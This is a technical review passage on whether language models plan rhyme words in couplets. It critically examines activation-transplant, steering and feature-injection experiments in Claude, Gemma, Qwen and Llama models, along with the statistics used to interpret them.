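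The change in that line begins two words before the rhyme, so a sound the model looks up late can still affect more than the final word. This doesn't show that the model was planning to end on "rain" when the line began.

### What the line break contains in Gemma-3-27B

A transplant at the line break is a better test, because it leaves the first line's last word in place, so the original rhyme is still the correct one. Gemma-3-27B still followed the transplant about two-thirds of the time. Transplants at the last word worked in the model's early layers but stopped working around layer 30, just as transplants at the line break began to work. Ma and Rui call this change a handoff.

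To find out how the rhyme reaches the line break, the researchers ranked attention heads by how strongly each attends from the line break to the last word. In the top three heads, at least 95 per cent of the line break's attention goes to that word. Replacing the outputs of these three had almost no effect, but replacing those of the top five together produced the new rhyme in 46 per cent of lines.

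A stricter version isolated the path between the two tokens:

1. Run the original prompt with only the last word's activation replaced, and record what the five heads write at the line break.
2. Insert those five outputs, and nothing else, into an untouched run of the original prompt.

This gave the new rhyme in 57 per cent of lines, which was 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole activation. Adding more heads eventually lowered the rate, to 32 per cent with fifteen heads. Random sets of heads had no effect, and neither did the outputs of MLP layers at the line break.

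These results fit the altered-input explanation well, since the five heads may copy only a sound to match. Later layers may use that sound to choose a word, but the experiment cannot show this, because Ma and Rui counted any ending that rhymed with the other word.

A transplant between two lines with the *same* rhyme would be more informative. Suppose Gemma usually ends the couplet with "light" after one first line and with "sight" after another. Moving the activation at the line break from the "sight" run into the "light" run should make "sight" more common if the activation contains a planned word, but should change the ending little if it contains only a sound. The two lines would need similar subjects, since the activation may also carry the topic.

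The best evidence for a planned word and the best evidence from natural activations come from different experiments. Injecting "green" in Claude 3.5 Haiku strongly favoured that word over others that rhyme with it, but the injected activation may have been stronger than any the model produces by itself. The transplants in Gemma-3-27B used natural activations, but showed only a change in the rhyme sound.

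Steering vectors showed the same pattern as the transplants. Ma and Rui made the vectors from 100 first lines for each of ten rhymes. Steering at the line break worked only in Gemma-3-27B, where the new rhyme appeared in 85 to 95 per cent of lines when they steered layers 30 to 40. Maar and colleagues also found a pronounced effect at the line break only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The transplant result for Gemma-3-27B is therefore unlikely to be an accident of the five pairs of lines used.

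The agreement is weaker evidence of what the line break contains. Averaging over many lines with the same rhyme keeps their shared sound but largely removes whatever ending each line was heading for. The higher success rate is also hard to compare with the 63 per cent from transplants, because the researchers enlarged the steering vectors and tested them on other prompts.

### A natural activation in an unnatural context

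A transplanted activation is natural only in the run it came from. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, warns that the activation may be incompatible with its new context. The proof by Mishra and colleagues implies that it is always incompatible in a strict sense, because the proof builds on an earlier result that different prompts almost surely produce different activations. The line-break activation from the "fear" prompt would never naturally follow a line that ends in "fright". No prompt would therefore produce the model's overall state after the transplant, and the same is true after steering.

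Ma and Rui's pairs keep the mismatch small, since the rest of the line is the same. But after the transplant, the last word and the line break indicate different rhymes, which makes a failed transplant hard to interpret. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that after a change at one token, the output can still depend on the others. In their film review, two words expressed the opinion, and replacing the activation at either one moved the answer only about half as far as replacing the whole layer. Maar and colleagues suspect that some information about the rhyme similarly bypasses the line break. The near-zero rates in Qwen3 and Llama-3 show that these models follow the last word when it conflicts with the line break, but they may still use the line break when the two agree.

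Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, offer a way to measure how far one effect depends on another. For the couplets, it would require four measurements of the score for the new rhyme:

interaction = both replaced − last word replaced − line break replaced + neither replaced

When only one activation is replaced, the other is held at its original value. If the interaction is zero, the effect of replacing both is the sum of the separate effects. Kadu and colleagues tested pairs of attention heads in GPT-2 small and found that the interaction was typically only 2.6 per cent of the later head's effect. It may not be that small in couplets, where the two tokens may be alternative sources of the same information. Ma and Rui's usual last-word transplant doesn't supply the second measurement, which requires holding the line break fixed,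 because it lets the model recompute the line break. Swapping the roles of the two first lines in the line-break experiment would approximate that measurement.

Ma and Rui also raise the more basic question of whether Gemma-3-27B reads the rhyme from the line break whenever it writes a couplet, or whether the activation there matters only when someone inserts it artificially. Two results suggest that the model does normally use this activation. First, transplants at the last word stop working around layer 30, so by then the model must have the rhyme from somewhere else, though tokens in the second line could have picked it up directly from the last word in earlier layers. Second, the model still completed couplets well when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to the last word alone, which left the model's own activation at the line break unaltered.

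But blocking attention also disturbs the model, and may have forced it to rely on a backup. A more direct test would replace the outputs of the five heads at the line break with their averages over many rhymes, while still letting the model read the last word. If the model then rhymed less often, or the words before the rhyme fitted it less well, that would show the model uses the copy at the line break in ordinary writing.

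## What success rates and strength curves show

Most of these interventions fail some of the time, and how often they fail depends on how strongly the researchers intervene. In the best-known result, Lindsey and colleagues injected features for "rabbit" and "green" in 25 poems, and Claude 3.5 Haiku ended its second line in the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. That rate also depends on the quality of the features and on the layer and strength of the injection, so it does not by itself measure how much Haiku plans.

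### The 70 per cent figure for Claude 3.5 Haiku

Seventy per cent of 25 is 17.5, so the figure probably doesn't come from one trial per poem. If the researchers tried both words in every poem, they had 35 successes in 50 trials. A standard 95 per cent interval for a success rate *p* in *n* trials, known as Wilson's, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

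which here gives 56 to 81 per cent. The formula treats all 50 trials as independent, but a poem that is easy to redirect towards "rabbit" may also be easy to redirect towards "green". If the two outcomes always agreed, there would be only 25 independent trials, and the interval would widen to 50 to 84 per cent. Neither interval allows for the choice of words. The researchers used only two, and "green" had already worked in the carrot couplet, so the rate for a typical word could lie outside both ranges.

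The figure is also hard to interpret without comparisons. Without an injection, a poem that rhymes on "light" would hardly ever end in "green", so the injection clearly has an effect. Injecting a random feature at the same strength would show how often any disturbance of that size spoils a line. The most useful comparison would be Haiku's ordinary rhyming rate. If Haiku normally rhymes 95 per cent of the time, the injected feature controls the ending less reliably than whatever the model normally uses. If it does so only 70 per cent of the time, the injection works about as well as anyone could expect.

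Maar and colleagues made this last comparison when they steered 23 open models from one rhyme to another. They generated 1,000 ordinary couplets for each rhyme and 1,000 steered ones for each of 20 pairs of rhymes. In most models, the steered lines ended in the new rhyme about as often as the ordinary lines ended in the correct one. The steered rate was substantially lower only in the base versions of Gemma3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were also among the worst at rhyming. By this standard, steering fully succeeds at a rate of 40 per cent if the model ordinarily rhymes 40 per cent of the time. These rates can't serve as a benchmark for Haiku's, because any word with the new rhyme counted as a success.

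In *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), injected words had their largest effect at the final token of the prompt. A table in the paper lists Haiku's 70 per cent beside 52.2 per cent for Gemma 2 2B and 77.7 per cent for Llama 3.2 1B. The Haiku figure is a share of lines, while each of the others is the probability of one word in the most successful of many trials. For Gemma, that word is "black", and the trial was the best of 264 combinations of prompt and word.

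The right figure to compare with a share of lines is the average of the probabilities, because it is the share of targets to expect when sampling one word from each combination. Jacopin's appendix gives enough detail to estimate this average. In Gemma, 16 of the 264 combinations reached at least 10 per cent, though none exceeded 52.2 per cent. Another five reached at least 1 per cent, and the rest were lower, so the average must lie between 0.8 and 3.4 per cent. For Llama, a first run with 47 combinations implies an average of at most about 7 per cent.

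Even these averages aren't a fair comparison with the Haiku results. Jacopin injected 67 different words in the 264 Gemma combinations, while Lindsey and colleagues chose two for Haiku. Jacopin also measured only Gemma's next word, while Haiku wrote whole lines.

### Partial success in Claude Opus 4.6

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reported their failures in more detail when they repeated the carrot couplet experiment on Claude Opus 4.6. Their tool, a natural language autoencoder, has two networks, which start as copies of the model under study. One turns an activation into a few paragraphs of English, and the other turns the English back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for matching the rebuilt activation to the original. In the versions the researchers tested, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals.

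The experiment had four steps:

1. Obtain a description of the activation at the line break after "grab it".
2. Edit the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese".
3. Turn both versions back into activations and subtract the original version from the edited one. Call the difference Δ.
4. Add Δ at the line break, at one layer, and let the model write the second line.

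They set the strength, α, relative to the length of the activation itself:

new activation = old activation + α × |old activation| × Δ / |Δ|

where the upright bars mean length. At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the original activation.

At strengths of 0.5 and above, no line ended in "rabbit". "Mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, in roughly equal numbers. In one clean success, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". Other lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat", which contains both of the edited rhyme words but ends in neither. Another ended in "mouse", followed by a bracketed remark about its humorous intent.

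The researchers report a success rate of roughly half. In an appendix, they add that fewer than 80 per cent of the lines ended in "mouse" or "house", because the text partly broke down. The success rate of roughly half may count only lines that also made sense. Since the two words were about equally common, "mouse" must have ended fewer than 40 per cent of the lines.

The edit makes it hard to separate planning from topic bias. The description presents the text as a comic verse about a rabbit and gives "rabbit" as the last word so far, although that word was "it". Changing the animal and its food therefore changes the poem's apparent subject as well as its ending. "Mouse" also fits the original sentence almost as well as "rabbit", so the model could keep "His hunger was like a" and replace only the last two words. The clean success is therefore little evidence that the model prepared for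 the new ending.

The appendix also reports a test closer to a transplant. The researchers replaced the whole activation at the line break with an activation rebuilt from the edited description and scaled to the original length. This did not change what Opus 4.6 wrote. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the same replacement consistently led to "mouse" if the autoencoder came from the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the plan.

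The failed replacement is stronger evidence about Opus than the partly successful steering. The replacement should have swapped "rabbit" for "mouse" in the activation, but Opus's output did not change. The rebuilt activation may have lacked whatever controls the ending, since the method loses 20 to 40 per cent of the variation. If it did not, the ending must have come from another layer or token. In that case, the steering may have worked only because it added "mouse" more strongly than the edit alone would have.

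The length of Δ would help to decide, but the steering formula divides it out. Suppose both rebuilt activations have length 1 and their cosine similarity is *c*, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction. Then

|Δ| = √(2 − 2*c*)

A strength of 0.5 matches the edit's own size only if the similarity *c* is 0.875. The two descriptions share most of their words, so *c* may well be higher. If it were 0.98, |Δ| would be 0.2, and steering at 0.5 would be 2.5 times the edit's own size.

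### Why an intervention can fail

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the rebuilt activations may be imprecise. All three explanations assume that Opus had a plan. Opus may instead have had no plan at the line break, and the steering may have created a preference that the rest of the sentence sometimes overrode.

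The failed lines provide some evidence that the vectors are imprecise. An imprecise vector should produce near misses, like the "hare" that ended one of Haiku's lines after an injection of "rabbit". Maar and colleagues found that multiplying their steering vectors by 1.5 or 2 gave more consistent results than their original size, and they think the extra strength makes up for imprecision. More example lines helped mainly the less capable models. For the most capable, a few examples or even a single pair was enough to make a good vector.

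If the original plan survives elsewhere, for instance because later tokens still attend to the old rhyme in the first line, the failed lines should keep their original ending. The steered lines from Opus didn't, since "rabbit" had disappeared at strengths of 0.5 and above. Those failures look more like the effect of a vector that was imprecise or too strong. In the failed replacement, however, the original behaviour did survive.

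It is harder to tell whether an intervention was at the wrong layer or the model had no plan, because the line stays the same in both cases. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) had a similar problem in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. When they steered models towards personality traits, some models, such as phi-4-mini-instruct, showed no clear effect. They could not say whether their vectors were poor, the model represented the traits in a way that adding a vector doesn't affect, or it didn't represent them at all.

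A successful injection does not prove that the model had a plan. Injection worked in 70 per cent of the 25 poems tested with Haiku, but Lindsey and colleagues found planned-word features in only about half of the poems they examined. If the 25 poems were typical, injection must also have worked in some poems where the researchers would have found no planned word.

### Why output bias also produces an S-shaped curve

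Researchers can also repeat an intervention at many strengths and plot how often the target appears. Output bias can produce either a smooth or a sudden rise, so a sudden rise is not enough to show that the model made a decision.

If an injection of strength *s* adds *k* × *s* to the target's score, it multiplies the target's weight by exp(*ks*). A word that starts with probability *p*₀ will have the probability

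p(*s*) = *p*₀ exp(*ks*) / (1 − *p*₀ + *p*₀ exp(*ks*))

This is the logistic function, whose graph is S-shaped. With *k* = 1, the same bias gives these results for a rare word and a common one:

| Strength | Rare word | Common word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.7% | 76% |
| 4 | 5% | 96% |
| 6 | 29% | 99% |
| 8 | 75% | more than 99% |
| 10 | 96% | more than 99% |

The rare word seems to have a threshold between strengths of 4 and 8, while the common word responds at once and soon saturates. The curves differ only because the words had different initial probabilities. The rare word reaches 50 per cent when *ks* equals ln((1 − *p*₀)/*p*₀), where *p*₀ is its initial probability, so the apparent threshold reflects how unlikely the word was at first.

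Bigelow and colleagues also found S-shaped curves in a task with one-word answers, where the shape could not reflect planning for a later word. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct whether it would say certain statements, some of them typical of a psychopath or a narcissist, and measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They assumed that a model represents each trait as a direction, and from this derived a formula in which steering adds a fixed amount to the log-odds (the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*)). On held-out data, the formula's predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.98, averaged over five traits.

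Adding example answers to the prompt, without steering, also produced S-shaped curves. Steering shifted these curves, so that the model needed fewer or more examples before it adopted the trait. An altered input can therefore produce the same curve shape as output bias.

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, go further and explain why a word may become more common and then rarer as the strength increases. They analyse a simplified model in which steering changes the output scores directly, so it has no later layers in which a plan could form. If each word *w* has its own sensitivity, *k*(*w*), then

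rate of change of ln p(*w*) = *k*(*w*) − average *k* of all words, weighted by their current probabilities

A word gains probability as long as its sensitivity is above the average. As the most sensitive words become more likely, the average rises, and eventually most other words lose probability. The total probability of the words associated with the target still follows an S-shaped curve. If "mouse" became rarer at high strengths in Opus, a more sensitive word, perhaps "cheese", could have displaced it without any plan breaking down.

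Taimeskhanov and colleagues tested these predictions on eleven models with up to 8 billion parameters. The probabilities of single words usually rose and fell as predicted, and the curves for whole concepts were mostly S-shaped. The exceptions included cases where punctuation became the most likely next token and the text broke down. They also prove that, when a vector is added at every token of the prompt, a transformer's output comes to depend only on the vector, and not on the prompt, as the strength grows.

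Strength curves are easier to interpret when plotted in log-odds instead of probability, because output bias on a single word then gives a straight line. A line that stays flat at first and then climbs steeply would suggest that later layers cancel small changes. One that levels off well below certainty would suggest that something else still supports the old ending, such as the last word of the first line. All three shapes can occur without a plan. Once the text breaks down into punctuation or repetition, further results tell us little about how the model normally writes.

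Averaging over many poems can also hide the shape of the curve. If each poem switched abruptly to the target at a different strength, the average would still rise smoothly. Researchers looking for a threshold therefore need a separate curve for each poem. For a single poem, 500 samples at each strength, the number Lindsey and colleagues used for the carrot couplet, would be enough to measure a rate near 50 per cent to within about 4 percentage points.

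### What the published strength sweeps measured

Jacopin varied the strength of rhyme interventions from 0 to 20 and found that the response grew roughly in proportion, levelling off at about 15. Jacopin also intervened on facts, for example by adding the difference between the model's activations for France and for Germany to replace "Paris" with "Berlin". These additions, however, largely disappeared after one or two layers if they were smaller than about 1.2 times the difference. Jacopin concludes that models handle rhymes and facts in fundamentally different ways.

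The two results are not directly comparable. In the rhyme sweep, Jacopin measured how much attention heads changed, not how often the model wrote the target word. The strength units also differ, since a strength of 1 means one copy of a feature's direction for rhymes but the whole difference between two activations for facts. A threshold of 1.2 for facts could correspond to almost any strength for rhymes.

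Another of Jacopin's sweeps did measure word probabilities. Jacopin injected "around" into Gemma 2 2B at strength 10, then tried to reverse the effect by injecting "back" in layers 23 to 25. The probability of "around" rose slightly, from 46 to 51 per cent. "Back" stayed very unlikely:

| Strength of "back" | Probability of "back", per billion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 9.8 |
| 10 | 120 |
| 15 | 1,300 |
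| 20 | 14,000 |

Jacopin takes this as evidence that the model's commitment to "around" is irrevocable. However, each increase of 5 in strength multiplied the probability of "back" by 11 or 12, and output bias would produce a nearly constant factor like this. If the trend continued, "back" would become as likely as "around" at a strength a little above 40. The sweep stopped at 20, so it may show only that "back" was extremely unlikely to begin with. Jacopin also notes that an attention head in layer 21 did not respond to "back", but changes made in layers 23 to 25 could not have affected a head in an earlier layer.

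The clearest example of a crossover in Claude 3.5 Haiku comes from a task without verse. Lindsey and colleagues asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and replaced its antonym features with synonym features from an English prompt. They set the synonym features to six times their strength in that prompt, a level they call unnatural. The intervention began to work at about four times the normal strength in all three languages. This wasn't planning either, because the answer was the next word, but the agreement between languages suggests that the features acted through later steps that the languages share.

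An intervention may need a multiplier above 1 because its vector is incomplete, not because it forces the model to do something it would never do. If a vector contains only a fraction *f* of the relevant change, it needs a multiplier of 1/*f* to supply the whole. By this reasoning, Maar and colleagues' multiplier of 1.5 would correct a vector that contained two-thirds of the change, and a crossover at 4 would suggest one that contained a quarter. But the prompt in the antonym experiment still asked for an opposite, so the injected features also had to outweigh that request. We can't tell from a crossover alone how much of the extra strength was needed to complete the vector and how much to outweigh the prompt.

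### Comparing the ending with the words before it

A more informative experiment would plot two curves against strength, one for how often the line ends in the target and one for how well the earlier words prepare for it. To measure this preparation, or accommodation, researchers could remove the last word of each new line, give the rest to the unmodified model without the first line of the couplet, and record the probability of the target. They should include every line, because output bias succeeds mainly where the target already fits the sentence, so counting only the successful lines would overstate the accommodation.

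If the intervention only biases output, the target word should become more common as strength increases, while accommodation stays roughly flat, or falls once the target starts to interrupt sentences. If the model plans, both should rise together. Accommodation should approach the level found in lines that the model ends with the same word without intervention, then fall if the intervention becomes too strong.

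Topic bias could also raise the second curve. As a control, researchers could inject a related word, such as "burrow", and measure the fit with "rabbit" in the same way. If injecting "burrow" improved the fit as much as injecting "rabbit" did, that would suggest topic bias. For altered input, accommodation should rise for both the target and other words with the new rhyme.

The horizontal axis should also show the range of strengths the feature reaches when the model writes couplets without interference. If accommodation improves within that range, the experiment is evidence about ordinary writing. If it improves only at several times the normal strength, the model can prepare for an injected word but may never prepare this way when nothing is injected.

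## Whether the rewritten text fits the injected word

To test whether a model adapts a line to fit the injected word, researchers have counted how often steered lines end in that word and read the lines to see whether the earlier words suit it. Both methods can make output bias look like planning.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, purely as an illustration. Suppose a model is partway through a line, and the next phrase is A with a probability of 90 per cent or B with a probability of 10 per cent. The line then ends in the target 1 per cent of the time after A and 30 per cent of the time after B. Without any intervention, the share of lines that end in the target is

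0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 3.9 per cent

and planning for the target would raise the probability of B to

(0.1 × 0.30) / 0.039 = 77 per cent

Output bias doesn't affect the choice between A and B. If it multiplies the target's odds at the end of the line by 50, the target's probability rises from 1 to 34 per cent after A and from 30 to 96 per cent after B. The model still chooses B only 10 per cent of the time. But about 40 per cent of lines now end in the target, and 24 per cent of those lines contain B.

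| | Lines with B | Lines ending in the target | Share of B among lines ending in the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 10% | 4% | 77% |
| Output bias | 10% | 40% | 24% |
| A plan that affects only the phrase | 77% | 23% | 99% |
| A plan that also settles the last word | 77% | 100% | 77% |

Counting successes can't separate the explanations, because output bias here succeeds more often than a plan that affects only the phrase. Looking only at the successful lines also overstates accommodation. B appears in 24 per cent of them, more than twice its usual share, although the bias never influenced the phrase. It would be easy to pick five successes that all contain B and conclude that the model had prepared for the target.

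Without any intervention, 77 per cent of lines that end in the target contain B, so 24 per cent is far lower than planning would produce.

Topic bias is harder to detect this way. A bias that multiplied the odds of B by 30 would also raise its probability to 77 per cent, and this could happen if B shared a subject with the target. So B's content matters as well as how often it appears.

### Haiku's sample lines

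A word can prepare for the target without being associated with it, and the reverse. One way to measure how far a word *w* prepares for the target is

ln [P(line ends in target | prefix + *w*) / P(line ends in target | prefix)]

which is positive if *w* makes the ending more likely, whatever its topic. "Carrot" is associated with "rabbit", but a line that begins "She peeled the carrot with a" will probably end in "knife".

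Lindsey and colleagues print eight successful lines from their test of Claude 3.5 Haiku on 25 poems. The lines end as follows:

| Original ending | With "green" injected | With "rabbit" injected |
|---|---|---|
| the peaceful night | the meadow's verdant green | the path of a lone white rabbit |
| enchanting us all | all the world is wet and green | like a timid hare |
| a bibliophile's might | vibrant and green | hop and bounce like a rabbit |
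| were never flawed | helpful and green | chat like a rabbit |

"Verdant green" fits well, but "verdant" means green, so topic bias could have produced it. The same goes for "hop and bounce". Topic bias is an unlikely source of "helpful and green", because "helpful" has nothing to do with green. But almost any adjective can follow "tried to be helpful and", so biasing only the last word would be enough to produce the line. "Chat like a rabbit" is similar, since rabbits don't chat and "friend" or "parrot" would suit the phrase better. In both lines, the earlier words fit the last word's part of speech but little else about it.

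The eight lines are more persuasive together than individually. Three of the four "green" lines join two adjectives with "and", and three of the four "rabbit" lines contain "like a". None of the original lines has either construction, and neither "and" nor "like" is tied to a particular topic.

Could selection explain this pattern? If the intervention doesn't change how often a phrase appears, then

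share among successes ≤ share among all lines / success rate

Because Haiku's success rate is 70 per cent, counting only successes can raise a phrase's share by a factor of at most 1.43. If "like a" normally appeared in 10 per cent of lines, it would appear in at most 14 per cent of the successes. The effect is much smaller than in the invented example, where only 40 per cent of lines succeeded.

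How the researchers chose which successes to print matters more. There were probably about 35, and they describe the printed ones only as "a few samples of success cases". Three of the four printed lines contain "like a", which would be good evidence that the injection changed the syntax if the lines were drawn at random. But if the researchers chose the most striking lines, the pattern could come from that choice. Publishing all the lines would show whether it does.

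The researchers list the line that ends in "hare" as a success for "rabbit", so the 70 per cent may include endings that only resemble the injected word. "Like a timid" fits both words equally, so any preparation in this line was for this kind of animal rather than a particular word.

### When the injected word inflates the count

In one of Jacopin's experiments on small open models, the injected word appeared often without the model preparing for it. Jacopin injected the feature for "around" at the line break, while the poem called for a rhyme with "about". Gemma 2 2B then began 703 of 720 lines with "around", so counting the lines that contain the injected word would give a success rate of 98 per cent. A typical line, "Around the beach he soon found out", opens with the injected word but still ends in the original rhyme.

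Before running the experiment, Jacopin chose to count lines ending in any word that rhymes with "around". Jacopin found 38 with the injection and 21 without, a difference that would arise by chance about 3 per cent of the time. But a line that has already used "around" is more likely to repeat it. When Jacopin left out the lines that ended in "around" itself, the counts were 23 and 17, and the difference was no longer statistically significant.

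A stricter count included only lines without the word "around". Of these, 17 of the 715 unsteered lines (2.4 per cent) ended in the new rhyme, and none of the 17 steered lines did. Jacopin concludes that steering removes the changes of rhyme that the model makes by itself, but the numbers don't support this. Even if steering had no effect on the rate, we would expect fewer than one of the 17 steered lines to end in the new rhyme.

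Repetition could also distort a measure of fit. After "Around the town, she went", "around" is a fairly likely next word, partly because it has already appeared. A test of accommodation should therefore keep the target word out of the text it scores.

### Regenerating the last word without the first line

Maar and colleagues devised a test that scores every line, whether or not the steering succeeded. They applied it to 23 models and ten rhymes:

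1. Let the model write the second line of a couplet, with or without a steering vector at one token before it.
2. Delete the first line, so that nothing in the text calls for a rhyme.
3. Delete the last word of the second line.
4. Let the model supply a new last word, and check whether it has the intended rhyme.

For example, "And stood for years, enduring every trick" follows a line that ends in "brick". The model is given only "And stood for years, enduring every" and has to continue it. If it chose these words to lead up to "trick", it should return to that rhyme more often than after an unrelated line. Deleting the earlier text also removes the steering, because the steered token was in that text.

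Some rhymes are common in any text, so the researchers needed a chance level. Let R(*i*, *j*) be the share of lines written for rhyme *i* that the model completes with rhyme *j*. The comparison is then

average of R(*i*, *i*) against average of R(*i*, *j*) for all *j* other than *i*

Each rhyme counts on both sides, so a common one such as "-ight" doesn't favour either.

Without steering, all 23 models returned to the intended rhyme more often than chance. With steering, they returned to the new rhyme about as often as they had to the original one. If steering had changed only the last word, the earlier words would still have suited the old rhyme, and the new rhyme should have appeared about as often as chance.

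These results are better evidence than a set of chosen lines, but output bias could still produce some of the effect. A rhyming word usually ends the line, so pushing the model towards a new rhyme also influences where the line stops. Suppose the model would have written "in golden rays that sing" and the push makes it write "in golden light". The model would have written "golden" anyway, but the word now comes just before the ending and suits "light" well. Maar and colleagues saw rhyming words arrive before a line would naturally have ended. When Hanna and Ameisen strengthened the features in Qwen-3 that mark the approaching end of a line, most of the models rhymed more than two words early.

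Steering also changed earlier words. To measure this, Maar and colleagues ran the steered model over lines written without steering and compared its predictions at every token with those of the unsteered model. In one line that began with "Now", steering from "-ee" to "-ight" changed Gemma3 27B's top prediction for the next word from "it" to "all". This test shows where the predictions differ, but not whether the new words suit the new rhyme.

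#### Topic and altered input

The unsteered result could be partly due to the first line's topic. A first line about a bird's wing makes a second line about singing more likely, and that line will tend to end in "sing" whether or not the model planned it. Steering helps separate the effect of topic from planning, because the first line stays the same while the rhyme changes.

However, the steering vector may contain a topic of its own. Many words that rhyme with "night" concern light or darkness, so a bias towards that subject could produce both "golden" and "light". The researchers reduced this risk by replacing some unbalanced sets of example lines with five lines for each of 17 words. Most words that rhyme with "ship" or "sit" also have no obvious subject in common. In Gemma3 27B, the steered and unsteered rates were close for the individual rhymes, which suggests the result doesn't depend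 on "-ight" alone.

The steering may still have worked by altering the input, because for most models it worked best at the last word of the first line, and Ma and Rui found that most models keep using that word as they write. If so, the evidence for planning comes from the unsteered lines, and the steering mainly helps to rule out the subject of the first line as the cause.

Jacopin is also concerned that the same multiplier of 1.5 has very different effects across models. The multiplier scales each model's own average difference in activations between two rhymes, which had a length of 4 in Llama 3.2 1B and 116 in Gemma 2 2B. Activations can also differ in size between models, so these lengths alone don't show that the comparison is unfair, but they do make it risky to rank models by how strongly they respond.

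#### Word order in sample couplets

Maar and colleagues also print five unsteered lines from Gemma2 9B that follow a first line ending in "weep". All five end in "keep", and two of them put the object before the verb ("their hidden sorrows keep" and "their secrets keep"). The usual order would be "keep their secrets", and reversing it lets the verb come last.

The researchers then steered the line break towards "-ight", using features from a sparse autoencoder, and 832 of 1,000 lines ended with the new rhyme. The five printed examples have endings such as "day and night" and "with all their might", and none puts the object before a final verb. Topic bias doesn't readily explain this change in word order. But inversion is common in rhymed verse, and once the model has written "their secrets", "keep" is an obvious next word. It would help to know how often the same model inverts the order when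 the rhyme is a noun.

After "brick", the same model wrote "a testament to stick". When the researchers steered it towards "-ore", it wrote "a testament to yore" and "a testament to lore". The phrase "a testament to" can precede almost any noun, and "stick" makes little sense there. The model seems to have reached the end of the line and then picked any word that rhymed.

#### Fit to a rhyme or to a word

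Regeneration measures whether a word fits the rhyme, so any word with the right sound counts. In a smaller experiment, Maar and colleagues tried to steer between two words with the same rhyme, "night" and "light". They generated 20 couplets for each word and kept only the first lines after which the model chose the intended word at least 80 per cent of the time, which left only a handful. They made a steering vector from these lines and applied it at the line break after "The forest path seemed to shrink quite tight".

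Steering changed the probability of "night" or "light" by at most 20 per cent in Gemma2 9B and 50 per cent in Gemma3 27B. The two words rhyme, so the vector must have contained something besides sound. It may have contained a planned word, or only the difference between lines about brightness and lines about darkness. The researchers tested one prompt and don't report whether steering made the words before the ending fit "night" or "light" better. They suggest that planning for a specific word may appear only in larger models.

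### The Qwen-3 couplets

Hanna and Ameisen reached a more negative conclusion. In Qwen-3, several features often represent a rhyme together, such as one for the vowel and one for the final consonant. The researchers found these features at the end of a couplet's first line and multiplied them by −3. They then added the corresponding features from a couplet with another rhyme, at seven times their original strength, and let the model write.

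In the 8B and 14B models, about 40 per cent of the steered lines took the new rhyme. The researchers compare this with the 14B model's usual rhyming rate of about 60 per cent. But they steered only couplets that the model had already rhymed correctly, so the selection made the rate without steering 100 per cent. The steering is therefore less effective than the comparison with 60 per cent suggests.

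Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. In the 8B and 14B models, a steered line departed from the original sooner than a line the model had sampled again at random. In the two smallest models, steering changed the line no more than resampling did.

To test whether the words written under steering suited the new rhyme, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered one. They gave each to the model with the first line still in place and the steering still on, then measured how often it produced the new rhyme. It did so about as often after the words written for the old rhyme as after those written under steering.

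They also tried the steered lines with the steering off. The model returned to the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time, compared with nearly 100 per cent for the original lines. The original lines had been selected because they rhymed, which would produce a high rate anyway, so the difference does not necessarily mean that their words were better preparation for the original rhyme.

### Whether the two results conflict

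Both groups tested Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, so a difference in model family can't be the whole explanation. The tests themselves differ in several ways:

| | Maar and colleagues | Hanna and Ameisen |
|---|---|---|
| What they steered | The average difference between two rhymes | Selected features for sounds |
| First line during the test | Deleted | Kept |
| Steering during the test | Off | On |
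| Comparison | Lines written for other rhymes | The original line from the same couplet |

Leaving the steering on makes accommodation harder to see. In the invented example, suppose a plan has raised B to 77 per cent, and the experimenter tests both sets of lines with the target's odds multiplied by 50. The target would end 81 per cent of the planned lines and 40 per cent of the ordinary ones. If the odds were multiplied by 1,000, the figures would be 98 and 92 per cent. With the steering off, they would be 23 and 4 per cent, nearly a sixfold difference.

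Hanna and Ameisen's steering worked only about 40 per cent of the time, so it cannot have been overwhelming in every couplet, but it may have been overwhelming in some and too weak in others. The earlier words would then have little effect in either group on whether the model wrote the new rhyme, even if some of them prepared for it. The researchers also recorded which word the model wrote, not its probability. If a better-fitting line raised the new rhyme's probability from 5 to 30 per cent but another word remained most likely, this measure could miss much of the improvement.

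Hanna and Ameisen chose the better comparison, because their two lines follow the same first line and so start from the same subject. Maar and colleagues calculate their chance level from lines that follow different first lines, which makes it easier to exceed if subject and rhyme are correlated.

The interventions may also have changed different things. Hanna and Ameisen say their rule for finding rhyme features misses many of them. The features it does find may mainly affect the final word, while an average difference between lines with one rhyme and lines with another includes anything that distinguishes them.

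The results are therefore compatible, because models may fit the last word or two to the rhyme often enough to exceed chance, while Hanna and Ameisen's change to Qwen-3 altered the earlier words without improving their fit. Applying Maar and colleagues' test to Hanna and Ameisen's lines, with the first line deleted and the steering off, would be the clearest check.

### Story openings steered towards a word

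Some of the Qwen-3 couplets did suggest preparation over a shorter distance. Hanna and Ameisen noticed that a few circuits contained a feature for a specific rhyme word that was active before the model wrote the word. These features often appeared with endings that take a few words to set up, such as "in the night".

To test them, the researchers took 100 openings from simple children's stories, each 5 to 15 tokens long. They set the features to three, five or seven times their original strength and scored each continuation on three conditions:

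- It contains the target word, which a program checked.
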